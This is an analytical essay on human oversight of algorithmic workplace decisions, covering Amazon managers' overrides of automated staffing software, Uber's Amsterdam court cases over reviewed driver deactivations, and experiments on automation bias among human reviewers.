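Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers from overstaffed parts of a warehouse to busier ones. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes as package volume changes, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of the June report by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. That is about 200 checks in a ten-hour shift. Not every check will produce a recommendation, but a manager who examined each recommendation properly would have little time for anything else.

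A second program, DOPLERS, calculates staffing plans. A third, Right Link Station, automatically records which workers have signed in to support jobs. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account of the July report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes all three as tools that Amazon first introduced to assist managers.

Right Link Station could help some workers, because support jobs probably include the "indirect" work that someone otherwise has to enter by hand. It would also give managers fewer chances to misreport where people are.

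The load-balancing pilot focused on "Container Build", the job of loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon's planners projected that the program could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, which values each hour at about $28. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time worker, the saving equals the work of almost 3,500 people. The effect on workers would depend largely on where the hours come from, since less overtime, fewer shifts and shorter waits between packages would affect them very differently.

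### How managers got round it

Some managers ignored the recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that others found what Business Insider's sources called "loopholes" to add staff hours. According to IT之家, Amazon acknowledged in its own documents that some warehouses put too many people in an area and hid hours by editing time records. This supports what the worker told Cheon and Erickson about hidden hours.

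In Slack messages from early 2026, a few managers repeatedly asked the people who ran the software to switch off the automatic staffing controls, or to let the head of each warehouse do it. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, in which the system restricts manual changes, one manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to suspend it.

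The objection worked quickly in this case, but the warehouse manager had to ask somebody else to stop the system. A less sympathetic colleague, or the same one on a busier day, might have refused.

The managers complained that the software overreacted to short dips in package volume and recommended cutting staff when the work was about to pick up again. They said it also took people away from urgent areas and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers. Some workers temporarily couldn't receive new tasks while the different programs synchronised. One manager wrote that the automatic moves had left packages circulating around the building instead of getting processed the first time, and wanted the system turned off until somebody fixed it.

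Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a message from another manager, who questioned whether the software moving workers understood that "6 foot three Henry that weighs 250 pounds is way better at chasing" than Henrietta, a 67-year-old under five feet tall and under 100 pounds. "Chasing" seems to mean catching up on late work.

Some of these complaints are specific enough for an engineer to check, such as packages going round in circles. Others are harder to assess. A manager who insists the area needs twelve people may know about a delivery the software has missed, or may just want two spare people. According to IT之家, some managers believed the work required more people than the software recommended, and some wanted to keep workers in their own area to maintain its output.

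### From advice to enforcement

Amazon's planners saw the overrides as evidence that advice alone wouldn't change managers' behaviour. They wrote that manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced limits. Shopifreaks quotes one planning document as saying "Enforcement is our highest-leverage mechanism" and "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

Amazon first tracked manual changes more closely. Its roadmap then called for limits on how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. One of the planners' goals for 2026 was to reduce how often managers intervened in staffing by hand, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) also reports.

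The goal of fewer interventions is a poor measure of whether the software works. Interventions would fall if the recommendations improved, but also if managers gave up challenging them or the system stopped accepting changes. To tell which had happened, Amazon would also need to look at late packages, injuries and wasted hours.

The planners also argued, reasonably, that they couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. If the software recommends ten people and the manager keeps twelve, nobody finds out whether ten would have been enough. But if Amazon enforced the recommendations permanently everywhere, it would no longer see what happens when managers decide. A better test would be to enforce them on some randomly chosen shifts but not others, then compare the results.

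Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, and that the software only gave managers better information while they still made the final staffing decisions. According to Amazon, the quotations came from an early planning document that recorded individual observations during the pilot, and the Slack channel contained comments from a handful of managers whom it had asked for constructive criticism. The company also called the projected savings hypothetical and inaccurate.

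Amazon had previously described a related tool, Project Eluna, in similar terms. An article on the company's website, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), presented it as an AI system that helps operators make more informed decisions.

Much of Amazon's reply is compatible with the documents. The pilot can be small even if the company plans a rollout to dozens of North American warehouses, and managers can have the final say now but lose some of it later. Amazon said its rollout plans might change, but the reported reply includes no promise that managers will keep the power to override. At least one test of enforcement had already taken place, since a manager asked for it to stop.

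Amazon's argument about the Slack messages is stronger. The messages came from a channel for reporting problems, and managers who were happy with the software had less reason to write there. They are good evidence of what annoyed some managers, but not of how many managers overrode the system or how often the overrides were right.

### Do overrides improve results?

Several field experiments in shops and warehouses have tested whether a company does better when its staff can depart from an algorithm's decisions. The results are less favorable to managers than the managers' own accounts.

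In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) examined how profits changed when a car parts retailer's merchants, the managers responsible for its products, could override its data-driven decision tool. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

But the merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature or declining products. A likely explanation is that a new product has a short sales history, so the tool has little data to learn from, while a merchant may have heard what customers or mechanics think of it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the data probably already contain most of what the merchant knows.

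If the same pattern holds in warehouses, a manager's judgement should be most valuable when something has just changed, such as a conveyor jamming or a lorry arriving early. On an ordinary shift, when the software has data from years of similar shifts, a manager who keeps two extra people is more likely to be wrong. A complete ban on overrides would therefore prevent the useful ones too.

At the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells warehouse packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. These departures generally made packing slower and less efficient.

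The researchers distinguished two reasons why packers depart from the instructions. In what they call information deviations, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In complexity deviations, the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, for instance because the items fit into the prescribed box only in one awkward arrangement. The packer then uses a bigger box.

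Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to force workers to comply. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

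So a company can reduce overrides by treating them as information about its software. If Amazon managers in one area keep refusing to release workers during short dips in volume, for example, engineers could make the software wait longer before it recommends a move. The comparison isn't perfect, because packers were following instructions about their own work and weren't responsible for anyone else's. A packer also has little reason to use a big box except that it is easier, whereas a warehouse manager who holds on to staff may be competing with other managers for them.

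Other experiments show managers using discretion badly, or not using it at all. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers received recommendations about when to order stock and how much. They kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* studied a pharmacy chain that had given local managers authority over prices. The managers didn't use it for the first two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

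The two-month delay also shows that managers may go weeks without using new authority to depart from the centre's decisions. An auditor who arrived in the first month would have found that managers had real authority but no sign that they used it.

People do seem to notice when software gets better. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research in which employees who adjust computer sales forecasts made fewer adjustments as the algorithms improved. But they reacted more strongly to a poor forecast from an AI system than to one from a traditional model. John Aloysius, who commented on the research, attributes the stronger reaction to higher expectations, since people know that AI systems have access to more data and more complex algorithms.

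This finding weakens Amazon's argument that managers will override even the best model out of habit. If warehouse managers behave like these planners, many of their overrides should disappear once the recommendations are more reliable. The finding also suggests that a bad pilot can do lasting harm, because a manager who has watched packages circle the building after an automatic move may take a long time to trust the next one.

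### Operational and protective overrides

These experiments measure overrides mainly by their benefits to the company, such as higher profits or time saved. By that standard, a manager who assigns an extra worker to a tired crew has made a mistake if the packages would have left on time anyway, though the crew might disagree.

Overrides can be divided into two kinds by their purpose. Managers make operational overrides to get the work done or to protect their own results, for example by keeping twelve people in an area to meet the hourly target. They make protective overrides to spare a worker harm, such as an undeserved warning, an unsafe task or an exhausting pace. Examples include dismissing a flag against a worker because the conveyor had stopped, or refusing to send someone with a bad back to lift heavy boxes.

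The managers' reported complaints about Amazon's staffing software are almost all operational. They concern late packages, idle staff and urgent areas without enough people. Even the message about Henry and Henrietta is about who is better at the job, rather than whether a small woman of 67 should have to do a physically demanding task.

Managers might give operational reasons for decisions meant to protect workers. A manager who wants a slower pace for the crew is more likely to persuade an engineer by mentioning late packages than by mentioning sore shoulders. In Poland, managers similarly used Amazon's official values to defend workers with poor evaluations. The Slack messages therefore show which arguments managers thought would work, but they can't rule out that some managers wanted to protect people.

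Operational overrides can still help workers. Suppose 12 packers handle 1,200 packages an hour, while 10 loaders in the next area handle 1,320. The software recommends moving two packers to loading, but their manager refuses. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all the packages have to go out.)

| | Packers | Packages per packer per hour | Loaders | Packages per loader per hour |
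|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager keeps the packers | 12 | 100 | 10 | 132 |
| The manager accepts the move | 10 | 120 | 12 | 110 |

The override gives the packers an easier hour but leaves the loaders with more work. The software would have divided the work more evenly. The packers' manager may sincerely want to protect the crew and still make conditions worse across the building, partly because someone else is responsible for the loaders.

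Who benefits from the override depends on what the software does with spare workers. If it moves them to teams that are struggling, overriding it may be unfair to those teams. If it calculates that ten packers are enough and the company sends the other two home without pay, the override protects two people's wages. The projected saving of nearly 7 million hours suggests that Amazon hoped to do more than even out the workload, although it disputes the figure.

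An operational override, like the relaxed discipline in Phoenix, helps workers only while it suits the company. A manager who keeps extra people today because the area is behind may release them tomorrow when it is ahead, no matter how tired they are, and may start with the slowest.

Still, these overrides show that deference to software isn't a fixed trait of managers. The managers who ignored staffing recommendations, looked for loopholes and asked engineers to switch the system off were confident enough to disagree with it. In the Polish interviews, too, the evidence that managers corrected forecasts was much stronger than the evidence that they secretly spared workers.

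One reason is probably who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the software takes two people from an area that needs them, the area's manager misses the target. If it wrongly counts 15 minutes against a picker, the picker gets the warning, and the manager may lose nothing by letting it through. Managers can also see a staffing mistake more easily. Packages pile up within the hour, while finding out that a flag is wrong means talking to someone and perhaps checking the maintenance log.

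This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these reports covers the same managers making both kinds of decision. The American managers who resisted the staffing software may also have been generous about time off task, or they may have been strict about it for the same reason they wanted more staff.

The distinction also affects how to interpret an employer's records. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its managers overrode the software 5,000 times last year. If 4,900 of those overrides were about how many people to put on a line, the total is almost no evidence of whether managers examine disciplinary warnings. The company would have to report staffing and disciplinary decisions separately.

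### What enforcement would do to the power to override

Amazon's pilot is in the United States, so the European rules on oversight don't apply to it. If Amazon used the same system in a European warehouse, hard enforcement could conflict with the AI Act once the Act's rules for employment software take effect in December 2027. Those rules require that an overseer be able to disregard the software's output, which would be hard if the software refused every manual change.

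However, the staffing software might not count as high-risk, in which case those rules wouldn't apply. A program that only counts packages and workers, and leaves a manager to choose who moves, probably doesn't allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. If Amazon responded to the complaint about Henry and Henrietta by adding data on who is strong and who is slow, the software would be much more likely to qualify. Accounting for workers' differences could therefore bring the software under rules that don't cover the cruder version.

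The GDPR offers little help with moves of this kind, because sending someone to another station for an afternoon is unlikely to count as a decision with a significant effect. But a packer who is often sent to unfamiliar jobs may work more slowly there and later be flagged for a low rate. The manager who reviews the flag could excuse the low rate, but under hard enforcement might not be able to stop the moves that caused it.

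Even where the AI Act applies, it doesn't require every manager to be able to override the software. An employer could assign oversight to a small central team and lock everyone in the warehouse out of the controls. This might satisfy the law if the team had training and real authority, and it would stop managers from hoarding staff at their neighbours' expense. But the team couldn't see packages piling up or know that a worker had a bad back. It would depend on managers to report such problems, as Amazon's product team depended on Slack.

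A target for fewer overrides could weaken oversight even if managers were still able to override the software. Each override would count against the project's goal, and perhaps against the manager. The advisers in Polish job centres made few corrections after learning that the ministry would check them. Warehouse managers might react the same way, and they would probably give up protective overrides first, since operational overrides at least help them meet their own targets.

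Enforcement also makes it harder to say who is responsible. If the software fixes the number of packers and Amazon still judges the manager by the area's output, the manager is held responsible for a result without controlling one of its main causes. The easiest way left to raise output would be to press the remaining workers to go faster.

A company could restrict staff hoarding and still allow protective overrides. It could limit how many extra people a manager may keep for the sake of output, but always let the manager refuse to move a worker on grounds of health, safety or fairness. Managers would sometimes misuse this exception, so the company would have to check a sample of their reasons. The Amazon plans, as reported, aim to reduce manual interventions without distinguishing between the reasons for them.

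## Who reviews a platform's decision to close a worker's account?

The staff who review a platform's flags often work in another country, so when they doubt a flag they can't walk over and ask the worker what happened, as a warehouse manager could. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber's decision to dismiss four drivers for fraud came from an office in Kraków, Poland. Uber has always said that people there reviewed the cases properly. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but a higher court there rejected it in 2023. Their rulings are among the most detailed public accounts of what a platform's reviewers are supposed to do.

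### From a flag to a closed account

Platforms mostly close accounts because they suspect fraud, can't confirm a worker's identity or see too many low ratings from customers. A fraud case usually starts with software. Uber's program, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect fraudulent activity, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the 2023 ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems have flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and for accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Uber has also accused drivers of installing software to manipulate its app.

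The platform may then suspend the account while it investigates. Even a short suspension costs the driver money. Someone who earns €120 a day and gets the account back after five days has lost €600, whatever the reviewer concludes. (The amounts are invented.)

Next, a reviewer is supposed to look at the case, and the platform sends the driver a message. Uber told all four drivers in the Amsterdam case that it had deactivated their accounts for fraudulent activity, but only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber also told them that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate the accounts, so they had no appeal, which is usually the last step. Uber said in 2026 that its policies let drivers dispute suspensions.

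Drivers with low ratings may get less review. The Dutch data protection authority says software alone sometimes closed their accounts permanently, which Uber denies. Uber told Sterling that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and argued that such a small number made the fine disproportionate. But the figure covers only one year and one reason for closing an account, so it leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud.

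Identity checks can depend on a very brief human judgement, such as that of the pieceworkers who compared Uber drivers' photographs.

### Three cases in Amsterdam

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in the Netherlands because its European headquarters are there. Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain the data platforms hold on them, supported the cases on behalf of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The Amsterdam District Court decided three of the cases in March 2021, and the Court of Appeal ruled on all three on 4 April 2023.

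| Case | Drivers on appeal | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, closed accounts | 4 | People had made the decisions | Solely automated for three drivers, but not for the fourth |
| Uber, access to data | 6 | Drivers had not shown that the software matching them with passengers affected them significantly | Uber must explain how it sets pay and allocates trips |
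| Ola, access to data | 3 | Ola must explain its automatic fines | Ola must also explain its earnings profiles and fraud scores |

Summaries of these cases often mix them up, especially their case numbers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, gives the appeal judgments as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, 796 and 804. The case about closed accounts, which involved four drivers, is probably 793, because Metikoš cites that judgment for the refusal of one driver's request, and that refusal happened in this case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists the same case as 796.

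Ola, another ride-hailing company, had a system that fined drivers for trips it classified as invalid. The district court held that these fines significantly affected drivers and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. The system imposed the fines itself, so there was no dispute about human reviewers, whereas in the case about closed accounts, Uber said that people had made the final decision.

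### What the court accepted in 2021

Uber told the district court that its software only flagged possible problems. According to the law firm De Clercq, a specialised team then investigated the facts, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. The team could close an account only if two of its members agreed.

The two-person rule can be a strong safeguard if the reviewers decide independently. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would spot 45% of wrong flags, as Ana did in the earlier example. With independent decisions, a wrong flag would lead to a closure only when both reviewers missed it, which would happen about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), so together they would stop about 70% of wrong closures. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, they would stop only 45%, the same as one reviewer alone. It is unclear from Uber's description whether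 the second reviewer could see the first one's answer.

The court accepted Uber's account without testing it. Under Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested Uber's explanation (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The ruling is therefore poor evidence that anyone in Kraków examined anything. Gellert et al. nevertheless called the case clear-cut at the time, because a whole team had made the decisions.

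Two of the drivers won a smaller remedy, a court order for Uber to show them the data behind its fraud accusations, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. Uber had not specified the fraud, so they couldn't tell which data it had used.

In a separate case that became public in April 2021, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about six other drivers. It stated that Uber had dismissed them "based solely on automated processing" and ordered the company to reinstate them. But the court ruled by default because Uber had not appeared. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Uber said it had learned of the case only a week earlier, because the union's lawyers hadn't followed the proper procedure.

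The court accepted Uber's account when the drivers didn't challenge it, and accepted the drivers' account when Uber didn't appear. Neither result is much evidence of how the reviewers worked. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) does report the six drivers' complaint that Uber gave them no further explanation and no right of appeal.

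### What Uber could not show in 2023

Uber gave more detail on appeal, saying that two members of its operational risk team made the final decision. It said its protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. A reviewer who followed those protocols would have come close to what the EU's data protection regulators want from an overseer.

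The Court of Appeal wanted evidence that this had happened. It found that Uber had not made "clear what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are", TaxiPoint reports. Uber also failed to explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator reports that the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

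For those three drivers, the court concluded that Uber had not shown that its review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court treated the decisions as solely automated, which brought them under Article 22 of the GDPR, and found that Uber had infringed that article.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

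Under the ruling, a company that relies on human review has to be able to prove it, and Uber couldn't. The judges did not watch the Kraków team at work. The reviewers may have studied these files carefully without leaving a record that would convince a court, or they may have clicked through them in seconds. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* later described the court as finding that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act", which is stronger than what the court said. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) quotes the court's more careful wording in a note by Jacob Turner, who had assisted the drivers' lawyer.

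Uber said that it was disappointed and that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", including "meaningful human review". It pointed out that the earlier court had acknowledged this review, but that court did so only because the drivers didn't contest it. Uber also said that the rulings concerned a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. This is a stronger argument, because three cases can't show how the team handled thousands of others or how it works now.

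### Is an interview enough?

The interview made the difference between the driver who lost and the three who won, so other platforms may conclude that they should speak to drivers before closing their accounts. This would improve the review of many fraud flags, because the accusation is about what the driver intended. A reviewer can see from trip records that a driver took a longer route, but usually not whether the driver wanted to inflate the fare or avoid a closed road. The records also don't show whether a driver who accepted a trip and then cancelled it ever meant to complete it. A reviewer who doesn't ask the driver has to guess or look for a pattern across many trips.

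But an interview doesn't prove that the reviewer listened. Suppose a platform interviews 1,000 drivers before closing their accounts and then closes all 1,000. Even if the platform produced a record of every conversation, with each reviewer's name and training, a court couldn't tell whether any of those conversations might have kept an account open without knowing how many of the flags were wrong. The Amsterdam court asked for examples and figures, which would have helped, but it didn't need to say what result would satisfy it.

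Reviewers can also find that a flag was wrong without interviewing the worker. If a driver's detours all happened on a day when police had closed a bridge, a reviewer could discover this by comparing other drivers' routes. The driver would then get the account back without any record of having been contacted, and would have no reason to sue. We therefore learn much more from lawsuits about the flags that reviewers let stand than about the ones they reject.

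### The driver who received less information

The interviewed driver also lost the claim for information about the decision, because the Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to learn the logic behind an automated decision applies only when the decision is solely automated. The other three drivers were entitled to know which factors Uber had considered and roughly how much weight each had.

Metikoš criticises this reading because software can be decisive even when a person formally makes the decision. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The Dutch reading gives platforms a reason to invest in human review, but a worker can learn less about the flag when the platform has good evidence of that review. A driver who doesn't know which rule produced the flag may have trouble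 answering it in an interview. In countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, platform workers avoid this problem because they can demand an explanation even if the software only supported the decision.

Uber had argued that it couldn't reveal the information in any case, because drivers might use it to get around the fraud checks and competitors might benefit. The first concern is reasonable, since a full list of fraud rules would help drivers invent the kind of tricks that Dasgupta and colleagues studied. But the court held that Uber could not withhold everything, because it could disclose some information about its system without giving away its secrets.

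### The penalties of October 2023

On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, what an earlier court order required. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so this sum covered 146 days, and the court let the daily penalty continue without a cap. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same amounts.

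According to ADCU, which represents drivers and is not a neutral source, Uber sent the drivers more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found unconvincing. It did not explain the profiling or the factors the software had used. Uber also argued again that the decisions hadn't been automated. The judge rejected this argument and wrote that Uber "may" be withholding information deliberately because it did not want to give an insight into its business.

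Uber still maintained that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts, and that this was standard practice when its systems detected possible fraud. It had now made this argument to three panels of judges and persuaded only the first. Even after the penalties, the public knew little more about those staff than it had in 2021.

### What the Dutch fine adds

In August 2026, the Dutch authority issued a fine that covered some of the same years but mostly concerned an earlier stage of the process. The Court of Appeal had examined permanent closures for fraud, while the authority, according to CNIL, found that no human intervened in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

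The two findings are compatible, because a platform can suspend a driver automatically and have someone review the file a few days later. Uber's defence, that people reviewed any permanent closure for fraud, also fits this sequence. If so, the reviewers would mainly be deciding whether a driver who had already stopped earning could start again. A conscientious reviewer would be under pressure to be quick, because every extra hour of review costs the driver income.

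The authority found that Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

### Evidence from other platforms

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the company that runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy. The first fine, €2.6 million in 2021, was partly because Foodinho had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest the algorithms' decisions, including decisions that excluded them from work. This failure was more basic than that of Uber, which had a review team but could not prove that the team did much.

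The authority opened its second investigation after a car killed Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Foodinho's system afterwards sent Galassi a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms and conditions. Nobody who knew he had died would have approved that message. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million and ordered it, among other things, to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

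These decisions are good evidence about procedures, since a regulator can demand a company's documents and inspect its systems. They are weaker evidence about individual reviewers. Even without a procedure, a support agent could sometimes have helped a rider informally, as warehouse managers do.

For *The Gig Trap* (2025), Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Nearly half of those who had lost access to an account said the platform later cleared them of wrongdoing. If that is typical, reviewers either miss a large share of wrong flags or see many of them only after the worker complains.

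The survey's results may well not be typical, because the survey was small and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. People who gave up platform work after losing an account would also have been harder to find, which would make reversals look more common than they are. A reversal can count in the overseers' favour, because somebody looked at the case again and changed the decision. Judging the reviewers would also require knowing how many workers appealed without success, and how many of those were innocent.

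### What a dispatcher can see and a reviewer can't

Dispatchers at food-delivery platforms are much closer to the work. Suppose a rider takes 25 minutes for a 15-minute delivery because police have closed a road. The dispatcher on duty might see several riders slow down on the same street, or hear about the closure from the rider. A reviewer who opens the file a week later would see only one slow trip and a flag.

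A dispatcher can sort out a problem with an order but probably can't reopen an account, and the reviewer who can reopen it may lack the facts to justify doing so. In an Amazon warehouse, one manager has both the facts and the power, at least for small penalties, because the manager who can see that the conveyor has stopped can also deduct the minutes. Platforms could better inform reviewers by letting dispatchers add notes that reviewers have to read. A note such as "road closed, four riders late" would take a few seconds to write and could prevent an undeserved closure.

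Remote review also has advantages. A reviewer in Kraków has no friends among drivers in London and no shift to fill if one of them is removed. The reviewer can also compare many trips by many drivers, which makes it easier to tell one unlucky detour from forty that all raised the fare. A remote reviewer with good data, enough time and a way to reach the driver could be fairer than a manager on the spot. The Amsterdam case was about whether Uber's reviewers had those things, and the company couldn't show that they did.

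Dispatchers and reviewers also face different consequences for being wrong. A dispatcher who ignores a problem soon has a late order and an angry customer. A reviewer who wrongly closes an account may never hear about it, especially if the platform tells the driver that the decision is final, but one who wrongly reopens an account could face questions if the driver commits fraud again. Reviewers in that position would have good reason to let doubtful flags stand, even if nobody told them to.

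### How little anyone has seen of the reviewers

Most of this evidence comes from drivers, who describe the messages they received, and from companies, which describe the procedures they wrote. Courts and regulators mainly check whether the company can support its description. The evidence includes almost no direct observation of the staff who decide whether to close an account.

Two studies come fairly close to answering this question. Gray and Suri wrote about the people who checked drivers' photographs, but those workers answered one narrow question and did not investigate fraud. Dasgupta and colleagues got the company's view from platform managers. Their study helps explain where new rules come from, but it doesn't show what happens when a reviewer suspects that a rule has flagged the wrong person.

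As a result, outsiders don't know how many cases each member of Uber's risk team handled in a day, how long a case took, or how often the two reviewers disagreed. The disagreement rate would be especially useful, because two people who independently judge hundreds of difficult fraud cases should disagree on some of them. If the reviewers never disagreed, they probably weren't deciding independently.

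More about the reviewers' work may come out in court. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation from Uber. If the case goes ahead and Uber again relies on its reviewers in its defence, it will need better evidence of their work than it gave the judges in Amsterdam.

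## Why do reviewers accept what the system says?

Uber's reviewers may have let doubtful flags stand because reopening the wrong account could get them into trouble. Overseers may also confirm wrong flags because they trust the software too much, have no time to check, or see nothing on the screen that contradicts the flag. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about when wrong flags will get through.

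| Explanation | What goes wrong | Reviewers should catch more wrong flags when |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer has evidence against the flag but trusts the system more | the same flag appears to come from a person |
| Too little time | The reviewer never gets to the evidence | the queue is shorter or checking takes less effort |
| Missing information | The evidence isn't in the file | the file contains more facts |
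| Fear of blame | The reviewer doubts the flag but expects trouble if an override goes wrong | someone else shares responsibility for overrides |
| Targets that reward agreement | Disagreeing hurts the reviewer's own results | the company stops counting overrides against the reviewer |
| Reasonable belief | The system usually is right, and the reviewer knows it | the reviewer learns that the system has got worse |

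Several of these reasons may apply to the same reviewer, and one approved flag is rarely enough to tell which. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to show that automation bias swayed an overseer when people disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing one condition at a time.

### The same score under a different label

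Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to act on an alert that is wrong. Reviewers who confirm a wrong flag make the second kind of error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a strict way to measure automation bias by counting only the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

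In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label said AI. The experts had the same evidence under both labels, so missing information can't explain the difference. They may have deferred to the AI label because they believed that AI marks more consistently than people do, but they had the student work to show them that the score was wrong.

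*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger deference. Its 528 participants, recruited in the United States through an online research platform, had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor changed their choices substantially.

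Many employers rely on this kind of human check. In a survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

However, the researchers had deliberately made the four qualified résumés about equally good. Participants who followed the AI didn't have to pass over a better candidate, and with less than a minute per résumé, the recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. The experiment therefore shows more about whether people notice a biased pattern, which is hard to see in a handful of cases, than about whether they overlook obvious mistakes. A manager would have the same difficulty if each flag seemed plausible but most were against one group of workers.

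### Professionals who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got nearly the opposite result when it tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

First, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of "applicants" from this group and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more. Some decided alone, some had advice from a generic AI that took gender and nationality into account, and some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those who had advice which kind of AI it came from.

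| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the applicants whom professionals hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 by the applicants whom professionals chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 by the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

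Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and rated the two as equally fair. Still, advice from the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, shifted their choices against women and Italians.

The Commission's researchers have emphasised different parts of this result. In an early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both are accurate, but readers of the later summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that the overseers were obedient. The conference version, *Understanding the Impact of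 Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the professionals lost by ignoring the AI, because the researchers tested the models on the same pool of applicants they had trained them on. The professionals also knew only six facts about each applicant, such as age, income and an interview score, and those without AI did no better than chance. Here, missing information led to uninformed overrides rather than uninformed agreement.

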